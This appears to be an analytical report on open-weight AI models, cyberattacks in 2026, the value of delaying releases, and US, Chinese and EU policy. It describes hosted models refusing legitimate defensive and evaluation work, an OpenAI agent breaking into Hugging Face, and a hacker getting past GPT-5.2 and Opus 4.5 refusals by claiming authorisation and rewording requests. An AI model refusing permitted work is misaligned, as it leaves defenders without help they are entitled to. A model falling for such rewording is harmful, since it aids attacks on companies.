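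| ConnectWise attacks, from September | Attempts on more than 2,250 cloud systems, some successful | The attackers used ARTEX, which works with almost any model |
| Japanese breach reports, October | 830 in 16 days | None |
| PHP flaws, October | Emergency fixes for widely used software | Researchers found the flaws with OpenAI and Google models |
| GitLab flaw, October | Disclosure of a critical flaw | None |
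| NCSC report, November | "A marked rise" since September | Open models and resold access, in unknown proportions |
| FBI and CISA warnings, December | "Numerous incidents", according to CISA | No breakdown by model |

The security company CrowdStrike identified the models used in the bank attacks because the attacker had left folders open on the internet. The folders contained settings for ARTEX and records of sessions in Claude Code, Anthropic's program for running a model as an agent. Claude Code can also run other companies' models, so someone who saw only the program's name could have blamed the wrong company. Bot Mutiny's *Hacker Used ARTEX AI and Claude Agents to Target South Korean Banks* (2026) notes that some of the sessions ran on GLM-5.3 and Grok.

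The hacker probably reached DeepSeek through a reseller. A reseller can run its own copy of a published model or pass requests on to the developer's service, and only the first method depends on open weights. So although the hacker used models from companies that publish their weights, the case doesn't prove that the hacker needed those weights to be downloadable.

CrowdStrike learned about Vapor Panda's methods in a similar way, after the group's control server exposed transcripts of its agents' work. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) reports that this group also used a mixture of models, including DeepSeek and "another commercial LLM".

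Without such mistakes, investigators have little evidence. A victim's records show login attempts, web requests and commands, and a command looks the same whichever model wrote it. The traffic can show that an attacker used ARTEX, because the program tries many variations at machine speed and by default does nothing to hide. It doesn't show which model was directing the program. The developer of a closed model may have a record of the requests and can match it to the attack, as OpenAI has done with propagandists. A hacker who runs GLM-5.3 on rented or private machines creates no such record at any AI company.

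Public reports probably understate the use of open models, since the most careful attackers are the least likely to be identified. Resellers also hide some use of closed models, because the developer sees only the reseller's account. Nobody can reliably calculate from the public cases what share of attackers use each kind of model.

### How a security fix can help an attacker

GLM-5.3's main strength was turning known flaws into exploits, and the number of known flaws was growing fast. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said that Linux kernel developers had fixed more than a thousand in October. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that, as of 3 November, officials had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation.

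Every security fix protects the people who install it, but attackers can compare the old code with the new to find the faulty lines. They can then work out how to trigger the flaw and take control of computers that haven't been updated. This used to take an expert days or weeks, which gave users some time to update.

Epoch AI tested how much of that time remains. Mozilla publishes security fixes in Firefox's source code before users receive the update. In October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into working exploits for six releases of Firefox, at about $1,000 each. In the example Lambert quotes, opening a web page was enough to let an attacker copy files from a person's computer.

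Attackers who build exploits faster have more time to use them. Suppose a fix becomes public ten days before the update comes out, and a user installs the update five days after its release. An attacker who needs 20 days to build an exploit is too late, but one who needs two days can attack that user for 13 days.

Software makers can respond by shortening the delay between publishing a fix and shipping it, but organisations that rush to install updates risk breaking their own systems. Okeke also reports that in November Google found an exposed server running an AI system built to exploit weaknesses before companies could fix them, so at least some people were trying this outside the laboratory.

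The same race took place over PHP, a programming language that runs an estimated 70% of websites. On 21 October its developers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws, known as PHP2Shell. The Next Web reported that month in *PHP rushes out emergency patches...* that researchers had found the flaws using OpenAI and Google models. Word leaked early, and the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation were among those that temporarily limited access to their sites. SC Media UK reported that by 26 October attackers had broken into a researcher's decoy servers, but there was no sign of mass exploitation. AI had helped defenders find the flaws first, and decisions about open weights played no obvious part.

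### Why an exploit is only one step

Someone with the Firefox exploit still has to set up a website, attract people whose browsers lack the fix, and find something worth stealing in their files. Breaking into a company takes more work, because the intruder usually has to gain wider permissions, move to other machines, and get the data out before anyone notices. A better exploit helps with only some of these steps.

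Many attacks don't need an exploit. An agent can carry them out through speed and persistence, without discovering a flaw or defeating a browser's defences. In one case that Okeke describes, an AI agent searched GitHub for keys that programmers had published by accident, found one and was copying a company's stored secrets within five minutes. Storm-0940's agents made more than 151,000 failed login attempts, at times 2,900 a minute.

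Open models could do much of it before GLM-5.3 existed. In an evaluation described by Lawfare, Kimi K2.5, an open model released in January, did about as well as the leading closed models on structured security tasks but was worse at finding and exploiting flaws. The South Korean bank hacker relied mainly on DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and used GLM-5.3 as a supplement. Cheap agents that could use ordinary tools therefore contributed more to the documented attacks than the ability that Anthropic had restricted in April.

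### Open models in defence

In July an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face's investigators turned to GLM-5.2 after hosted models refused to handle material from the attack. Models can refuse defenders because someone studying malicious code may ask the same question as a criminal writing it. When SaferAI tested Claude Opus 4.7's hacking ability, the model refused so often that the testers could not finish, according to The Next Web. GLM-5.2 refused none of the attack tasks.

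Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can then stop millions. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI says this is overstated, because a criminal gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. David Chismon, a senior technologist at the NCSC, also expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defences are not yet reliable enough.

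The Hugging Face case is good evidence that defenders sometimes need a model that nobody else can switch off or restrict. It is weaker evidence about whether open models help defenders more than attackers overall, because a developer could meet the same need by approving security teams in advance, and few victims have Hugging Face's expertise. Saxe argues that because open models are dangerous and attackers already have them, companies should give defenders the best closed models as widely as possible, even if some attackers also get access.

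### Would an open Mythos have been "more or less fine"?

In early October Nathan Lambert, who helped build OLMo, argued that the warnings about Mythos had been wrong. GLM-5.3 had matched Mythos's hacking ability more than a month earlier, and Lambert saw little public evidence that much had changed. Lambert wrote that the world would have been "more or less fine" if the weights of Mythos had become public in April. In Lambert's view, security incidents would have increased, but as an acceleration of existing trends and not a new kind of danger.

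That argument soon became harder to defend. On 7 October CrowdStrike reported that GLM-5.3 had been used in the bank attacks. The PHP and GitLab disclosures followed, and people began talking about "Black October". On 30 October Lambert still largely stood by the argument but admitted being nervous about it, and conceded that "fine" was a poor description of an expensive and turbulent period. Lambert also gave more credit to safety researchers who had predicted instability rather than collapse.

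Critics had told Lambert that AI safety advocates never predicted a true disaster, but at least one prominent commentator, Wiblin, did. Lambert also replied that what matters is how people hear a warning. That answer is less persuasive because it makes careful speakers responsible for other people's exaggerations.

A better reply to Lambert is that GLM-5.3's release in August cannot show what an open release of Mythos would have done in April. Between those dates, defenders used Mythos to find flaws, and software makers had time to fix some of them. If Mythos had been open, attackers would have got it on the same day as defenders. GLM-5.3 also did worse than the leading closed models on long attacks, which matter most to someone trying to break into a company unaided.

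"Acceleration" describes the autumn better than "chaos", though. CISA said that the frameworks changed the pace of attacks but not the techniques, and the NCSC said much the same. The flood of zero-day attacks that Mowshowitz described had not appeared. Skinner reports that officials blamed technical faults for most of the large outages that hit Microsoft's services and several American agencies in November. Lambert warned against treating a suspected theft of billions from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance as evidence, because that industry had a long history of hacks before AI.

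Only 99 days passed between GLM-5.3's release and the FBI's warning. That was long enough to show that hackers use open models in serious attacks and that publishing a model this good at building exploits does not bring down the internet within weeks, but not to rule out a rare catastrophe. An event that happens once in five years on average has about a 95% chance of not happening in a given 99 days. Spies also try to stay hidden, so some intrusions from this period may come to light much later.

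The timing also cannot separate the effect of GLM-5.3 from that of ARTEX, which came out in July and whose misuse the FBI traced back to at least August. Earlier open models and resold closed ones could have run ARTEX even if Z.ai had never published GLM-5.3. Closed models were improving over the same months, and investigators had begun looking harder for signs of AI. A wave of attacks within days of each security fix would be a clearer sign of GLM-5.3's influence, because Epoch AI showed that the model could do that work cheaply.

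## What does holding a model back achieve?

Selected defenders had Claude Mythos Preview for almost five months before anyone could download a model that built exploits about as well. The value of those months depends on the attacks prevented, the flaws fixed, and the uses everyone else had to do without during that time.

### Adding up the value of a delay

A simple formula combines these effects:

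value of a delay = hT + S − bT

T is the number of months during which nobody can download a model with the ability. Open access would add harm h and bring benefit b in each of those months. S is the harm avoided later because people improved their defences during the delay.

The figures in this example are invented, because nobody has measured them for a real model. Suppose open access to a model would cause $100 million of extra damage and bring $120 million of benefits each month, and its developer holds it back for five months. If defences stayed the same, the damage over the two years after release would be $2.4 billion. If defenders used the delay well, they would cut that by 20%, or $480 million.

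| $ million | Defenders use all five months | Defenders do nothing | A rival releases after two months, and defenders use the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm avoided during the delay (hT) | 500 | 500 | 200 |
| Harm avoided later (S) | 480 | 0 | 192 |
| Benefits forgone (bT) | −600 | −600 | −240 |
| Net value | 380 | −100 | 152 |

With these numbers, the delay is worthwhile only if defenders use it. If a rival releases a model openly after two months, the delay ends for everyone, even if the original developer keeps its own weights private for the remaining three months. The last column is based on the assumption that defenders achieve two-fifths as much in two months as they would in five.

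Short delays are probably worth less than that, because a fix protects nobody until it reaches users. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, a study by Anthropic, found that the median security fix for Firefox took 19 days to get into a release. A two-week delay would end before at least half of those fixes reached users. Firefox is close to the best case because it updates itself. Companies often need many weeks or months to repair their software.

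The formula also counts every attack that doesn't happen during the delay as harm avoided, although some are only postponed. If companies ignore their security until the first break-ins, the same damage happens five months later. The $500 million is then removed from the "do nothing" column, and the delay costs $600 million.

Withholding weights prevents less harm when criminals can get similar help from a closed service. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a young man in Addis Ababa who hacked at least 14 companies with help from Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, both closed models. He told the models that he had permission to test the companies' security. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one request and Opus 4.5 flagged nine, and he got round each refusal by rewording the request. Access to Mythos Preview, by contrast, was limited to organisations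 Anthropic had selected.

Holding a model back can mean giving up better defence against cyberattacks. Ng's *When Guardrails Go Wrong* (2026) points out that Hugging Face could investigate its July break-in without sending stolen passwords and other sensitive records to an outside supplier because it used an open model, GLM-5.2.

### Four delays compared

| Model | Length of the delay | Who set the length | What people did with the time |
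|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | Nine months until OpenAI published the full model, but about six until others published a copy | OpenAI, then two students | OpenAI and its partners studied misuse and built detectors |
| GPT-4 (2023) | About 14 months, until DeepSeek-V2 in May 2024 | DeepSeek, because OpenAI never published the weights | OpenAI sold access and cut off some state-backed hackers, while governments debated rules for later models |
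| Mythos Preview (2026) | 143 days for building exploits, and possibly longer for hacking in general | Z.ai, because Anthropic never planned an open release | Selected defenders searched important software for flaws |
| GLM-5.3 (2026) | 14 days | Z.ai | Security partners tested the model, and Z.ai added safeguards that users can remove |

The longest of these delays was GPT-4's. It took 14 months before people could download a model equal to it, but the fears about GPT-4 concerned biological weapons and persuasion, which no software update protects against. Mythos Preview's delay was about a third as long but more useful, because it gave defenders something definite to do. TechSpot's *Mozilla uses Anthropic's Mythos to uncover 271 bugs in Firefox 150* reports that Mozilla found those bugs with the model. Mozilla's Bobby Holley said that a top human researcher could have found the same bugs,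 but that the model made the search much cheaper.

*We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), from the Stimson Center, an American think tank, argues that organisations already struggled to repair software flaws as fast as people reported them, and that a model which finds more makes the backlog worse. It also notes that the Trump administration proposed cutting $700 million from the 2027 budget of CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency. Restricting a model to give defenders more time makes little sense if the government cuts cybersecurity spending during that time.

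On 9 June, 63 days after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of Mythos with filters that pass risky requests to the older Opus 4.8. Stimson Center reports that three days later Amazon told White House officials about a way around the filters, which led to the export controls that took both models offline until July. None of this affected Z.ai, which determined when people could download a model with similar abilities.

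### Were the earlier fears false alarms?

The best-known argument for discounting the warnings about Mythos appeared in Interconnects in April. Nathan Lambert wrote there that people had called open models extremely dangerous when OpenAI withheld GPT-2 and again when it released GPT-4, and that "both of these waves came and went". Lambert has a stake in the question, since he builds open models and Interconnects later signed an open letter defending them.

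He still saw value in delay, calling it "a total blessing" that open models reproduce a closed laboratory's abilities only after 6 to 18 months. He also accepted that hacking was a more tangible danger than earlier ones, and that publishing a model above some level of hacking ability might be "morally grey".

Past false alarms are a good reason to trust the next warning less, but a rough calculation shows that two of them don't justify ignoring it. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance that the next warning is right as (s + 1)/(n + 2), where s is the number of earlier warnings that were right and n is the total. The estimate is 50% with no earlier warnings and 25% after two false alarms, and even a 25% chance of severe damage would justify considerable caution. Lambert agrees that image generators did bring a flood of sexual deepfakes, and counting that as a correct warning raises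 the estimate to 40%.

GPT-2 is also a poor example of a failed prediction, because holding it back was meant as practice for stronger models. OpenAI called the decision an experiment, and Jack Clark wanted the field to have a precedent for handling such models. OpenAI is partly responsible for the decision being mistaken for a prediction, since it published a list of frightening misuses alongside its announcement.

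Another reply is that a lack of harm after a delay does not show that the delay was unnecessary. If defenders repair a flaw in May and attackers get the tool to exploit it in August, nothing happens, and the warning looks exaggerated. This argument is strong for Mythos, because defenders did repair flaws, but weak for GPT-2, because nobody used the nine-month delay to build a defence that later stopped a flood of fake news. People can also use it to excuse any failed prediction, so those who make it should be able to name what the delay prevented.

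The most important difference is that people now fear different abilities. Warnings about GPT-2 concerned fake text, while warnings about GPT-4 often concerned biological weapons. GPT-2's harmless history is therefore very weak evidence about whether a model can break into a browser.

Reassuring test results also go out of date quickly. In July, American and British government testers found that Kimi K3 never reached the most serious level of attack on any of ExploitBench's 41 tasks, while the best closed models, with their safeguards off, reached it on an average of 20. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* cited this result in August as a sign that the alarm might be greater than the threat. By the end of October, Japanese testers had found that GLM-5.3 reached the most serious level on eight tasks.

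People who discount the new warnings need to show that the ability in question does little harm even when defenders have had no time to prepare. GPT-2 meets that standard, since a full-size copy was public from August 2019 and nobody has traced serious harm to it. Open models as capable as GPT-4 have been available since May 2024 without any known biological attack, but such attacks are so rare that their absence proves little.

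People who defend delaying a model's release would have to show that the delay protected someone. For Mythos, they could list the flaws that Anthropic's partners found and pick out those that users were protected against by 28 August, when Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights. They could then test how many of those flaws GLM-5.3 can exploit in the unrepaired software. A large number would be good evidence that the delay prevented attacks.

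### The July argument over a ban

Kimi K3's launch in July turned the question into a political dispute. American officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open models. On 24 July Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, shared an open letter against restrictions, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). More than 200 companies and organisations eventually signed it, including Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Google and OpenAI.

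The letter argues that open models lower costs, increase competition and free customers from depending on one supplier. It admits that developers lose control of published weights and that altered copies are hard to trace. But it says defenders need models as capable as those attackers use, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. It asks the government to fund shared data and computing and to avoid "premature restrictions".

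Many of the signatories would profit from this policy. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, and Microsoft and Amazon rent out computers with those chips. In *AI #179 Part 2*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that such companies want models to become cheap because that increases demand for what they sell. He also points out that the letter bases its safety argument on open-source software, whose code outsiders can read and correct. They cannot read a model's weights in that way. The letter is more convincing on price and independence than on safety, and it does not say what should happen when a model becomes very good at hacking.

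Anthropic did not sign. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) calls it the most prominent holdout and reports accusations that it wanted to protect its closed models from competition. In a statement for Anthropic, Amodei replied that the company had never advocated a ban. He called open models without dangerous abilities "a public good", and said that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would not stop criminals. He proposed three measures instead:

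- keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China
- act against companies that distil American models on an industrial scale
- require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed

Amodei mainly fears that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI, which could happen whether or not that government publishes the weights. He also disputes the letter's claim that wide access helps defenders. He argues that in biology, a capable model might help someone make a pandemic virus quickly, while producing and distributing a vaccine takes much longer.

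All three measures would also slow Anthropic's competitors, though this doesn't make the measures wrong. The harder problem, which Amodei doesn't address, is what should happen when a model fails a test. The developer of a closed model can add filters and try again, but users can remove an open model's safeguards. If developers may not release a model that fails, mandatory testing would in effect ban open models above some level of ability, which is close to what Seger and colleagues proposed in 2023.

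Other critics worry more about Chinese influence than about hacking. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's China committee published a joint report by their Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar. It compares Chinese models to equipment from the telecoms company Huawei, which small American carriers bought because it was cheap and which later cost taxpayers billions to remove. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the investigation focused on Airbnb, DoorDash (which had signed the July letter) and the maker of the programming tool Cursor.

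The chairmen want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, but they also want the United States to build competitive open models. Their report is therefore about who should make open models rather than whether anyone should publish them. Barring a Chinese model from a power station might protect the station from hidden faults in the model, but it wouldn't stop a hacker from using the same model to attack the station.

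### Defenders first, or wait for a small disaster?

*The Defender's Window*, by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, comes closest to treating delay as a deliberate policy. Brockman wrote on 17 August that the company had begun giving only trusted defenders access to its strongest hacking abilities, and that open models were a few months behind. He expected GLM-5.3, which was released eleven days later, to "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". He urged companies to use the time to search their own systems for weaknesses.

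For example, he asked ChatGPT to check his personal website. It found 13 problems in about 15 minutes and then spent an hour fixing them. This suggests that a small organisation could do a lot during a short delay, though a bank or hospital has far more systems to check and cannot change them as freely.

Brockman's advice also promotes OpenAI's products. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* describes two levels of access for approved defenders, one to general models with adjusted safeguards and one to models trained for security work. Brockman did not call for a ban, and OpenAI had signed the July letter. When journalists asked him about a ban on Chinese models, he said that "having more models is a good thing", according to Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026). Fortune notes that he gave $26 million in January to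 a fund supporting President Trump, which gives him a stake in good relations with the administration.

Scott Alexander, who writes often about the dangers of AI, argues for waiting in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*. He expects open models to cause serious hacking damage, but thinks the public resists precautions before a disaster and demands them afterwards. He therefore argues that people worried about AI should state their prediction, save their political influence, and let governments react when the first small disaster comes. He thinks closed models will give about six months' warning of what open ones will be able to do. He also takes the benefits of open models seriously, because only an open model can truly belong to its user.

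Alexander's argument is about what campaigners should do, not whether developers should publish. Its weakness is that governments cannot undo a release. A ban after the first disaster would stop new models, but criminals would still have the model that caused the disaster and any better ones that developers had published since. Waiting works if early disasters come while the damage that the best open models can do is still limited.

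Small attacks seem likely to give warning of larger ones in hacking, where attacks happen every day. The case is harder to make for biology, as Alexander acknowledges. He expects AI to make biological attacks twice as deadly before it makes them a thousand times as deadly, so he expects a small attack to come first. Going from twice to a thousand times takes about nine doublings. If each took six months, the warning period would last four and a half years. At the historical rate of about 0.72 attacks a year, the chance of seeing no attack in that time would be about 4%. If each doubling took two months, the period would last 18 months and the chance would be 34%. These figures are optimistic, because an attack would serve as a warning only if the attacker had used AI and investigators found out. Alexander replies that AI would probably also make attacks more frequent.

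Uren, writing for Lawfare in June, thought it was already too late to keep hacking ability from criminals. He called the attempt "an unwinnable battle" and wanted governments to plan for a world in which everyone has a model like Mythos on their desk. The Stimson Center also favours stronger defences over restricted access, but accepts that a temporary limit may have been right for Mythos. Uren may be right that restriction always fails in the end, but under the formula, what people do before it fails still counts as a benefit of the delay. The two policies also depend on each other, since the main benefit of a delay is the chance to improve defences.

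### What Beijing is considering

The leading open models are Chinese, so the Chinese government's choices affect their availability more than Washington's do. In July, Chinese officials talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the most advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). The officials wanted to protect national security and keep control of the technology. Li (2026), in *US-China AI rivalry, part 2*, reports that the possible controls covered model weights, training data and chip designs.

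The risk of misuse is another reason to hold a model back. *China weighs open-weight AI’s security risks against national tech innovation strategy* (Shen, 2026) quotes Mark Witzke, a researcher who thinks China may decide, as the United States did with Mythos, that some models are too dangerous to release.

Later that month President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that countries should encourage open source. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) notes that his next point was the need for security and control. Chinese law routinely gives development and security equal weight, and the article concludes that Beijing had not yet decided how to balance them, though some observers took Xi's remark about open source as a decision in favour of openness. Z.ai published GLM-5.3 eleven days after the article, so any new limits had not stopped the release that mattered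 most for hacking.

Companies have begun to write their own rules for releasing models. On 3 December DeepSeek announced that a model approved for its online service will need separate approval before the company publishes the weights, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). DeepSeek will compare each model with the strongest open model available and with leading closed models, which is a marginal-risk test of the kind Kapoor and colleagues recommended. However, the baseline for this test rises after every release.

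### Do American and European rules reach open models?

No US federal law requires a developer to get permission before publishing a model's weights. President Trump's order of 2 June lets the government examine selected frontier models for up to 30 days before release, but participation is officially voluntary. In practice the government can put heavy pressure on an American company, as it did on Anthropic, but it has much less power over a company in Beijing that publishes its weights.

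Two bills introduced in the summer of 2026 would leave most open models alone. Mowshowitz describes the FRONTIER Act as a national version of California's reporting rules, with licensing only for developers that have very large revenues and AI spending. The AI Kill Switch Act would require large providers to be able to shut a model down in an emergency. It covers only models that a company hosts, since nobody can switch off downloaded copies. Mowshowitz argues that no law can both let anyone publish any model and prevent catastrophic misuse, so lawmakers have to choose. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reports that Congress was also advancing legislation to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones.

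California's SB 53 does cover the largest developers of open models, but it cannot stop a release.

European law reaches further, because the AI Act's duties for models that pose "systemic risk" cover open models, including those that foreign companies offer in the European Union. The Commission can also designate a model below the Act's computing threshold, such as DeepSeek-V3, as a systemic risk because of its abilities. But it can't retrieve copies that people have already downloaded, so the rules can delay an open release only if the Commission acts before publication or the developer fears the penalty.

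### One company, one country or several

A company that withholds a model delays the spread of its abilities only until a competitor publishes an equally capable one. Evidence from 2026 suggests that this takes about four to eight months. The company can use that time well if it gives defenders access to the model, as Anthropic did, and if they can prepare for what the model can do.

People often confuse two kinds of national ban. A ban on using Chinese models, which American officials considered in July, would affect law-abiding companies but not criminals. A ban on publishing models would bind only developers in the country that imposed it. In December 2026, an American publishing ban would not affect the most capable model that anyone can download, Kimi K3.1 Pro, because it is Chinese. Interconnects argues that such a ban would make the United States permanently lose influence over open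 AI. A Chinese publishing ban would have more effect, because the best open model would then be Amazon's Ergo, which is about three months behind Kimi K3.1 Pro. However, copies of the Chinese models already published would remain in use.

An agreement between the United States and China could delay open access for longer. Amodei says safety tests need to be global to work, and thinks China might cooperate on biological weapons because a pandemic would harm it too. The two governments were planning talks on AI in July, but Li describes both as tightening control over their own technology while their rivalry continued. If China sees open models as its best way to compete with richer American companies, it has less reason to accept limits on them.

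Falling costs would weaken even a successful agreement. If the cost of matching a given model fell by a factor of 2.8 each year, as it has for GPT-2, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost about $4.6 million in three years. Governments might persuade the few companies that can spend $100 million, but far more organisations could afford $4.6 million.
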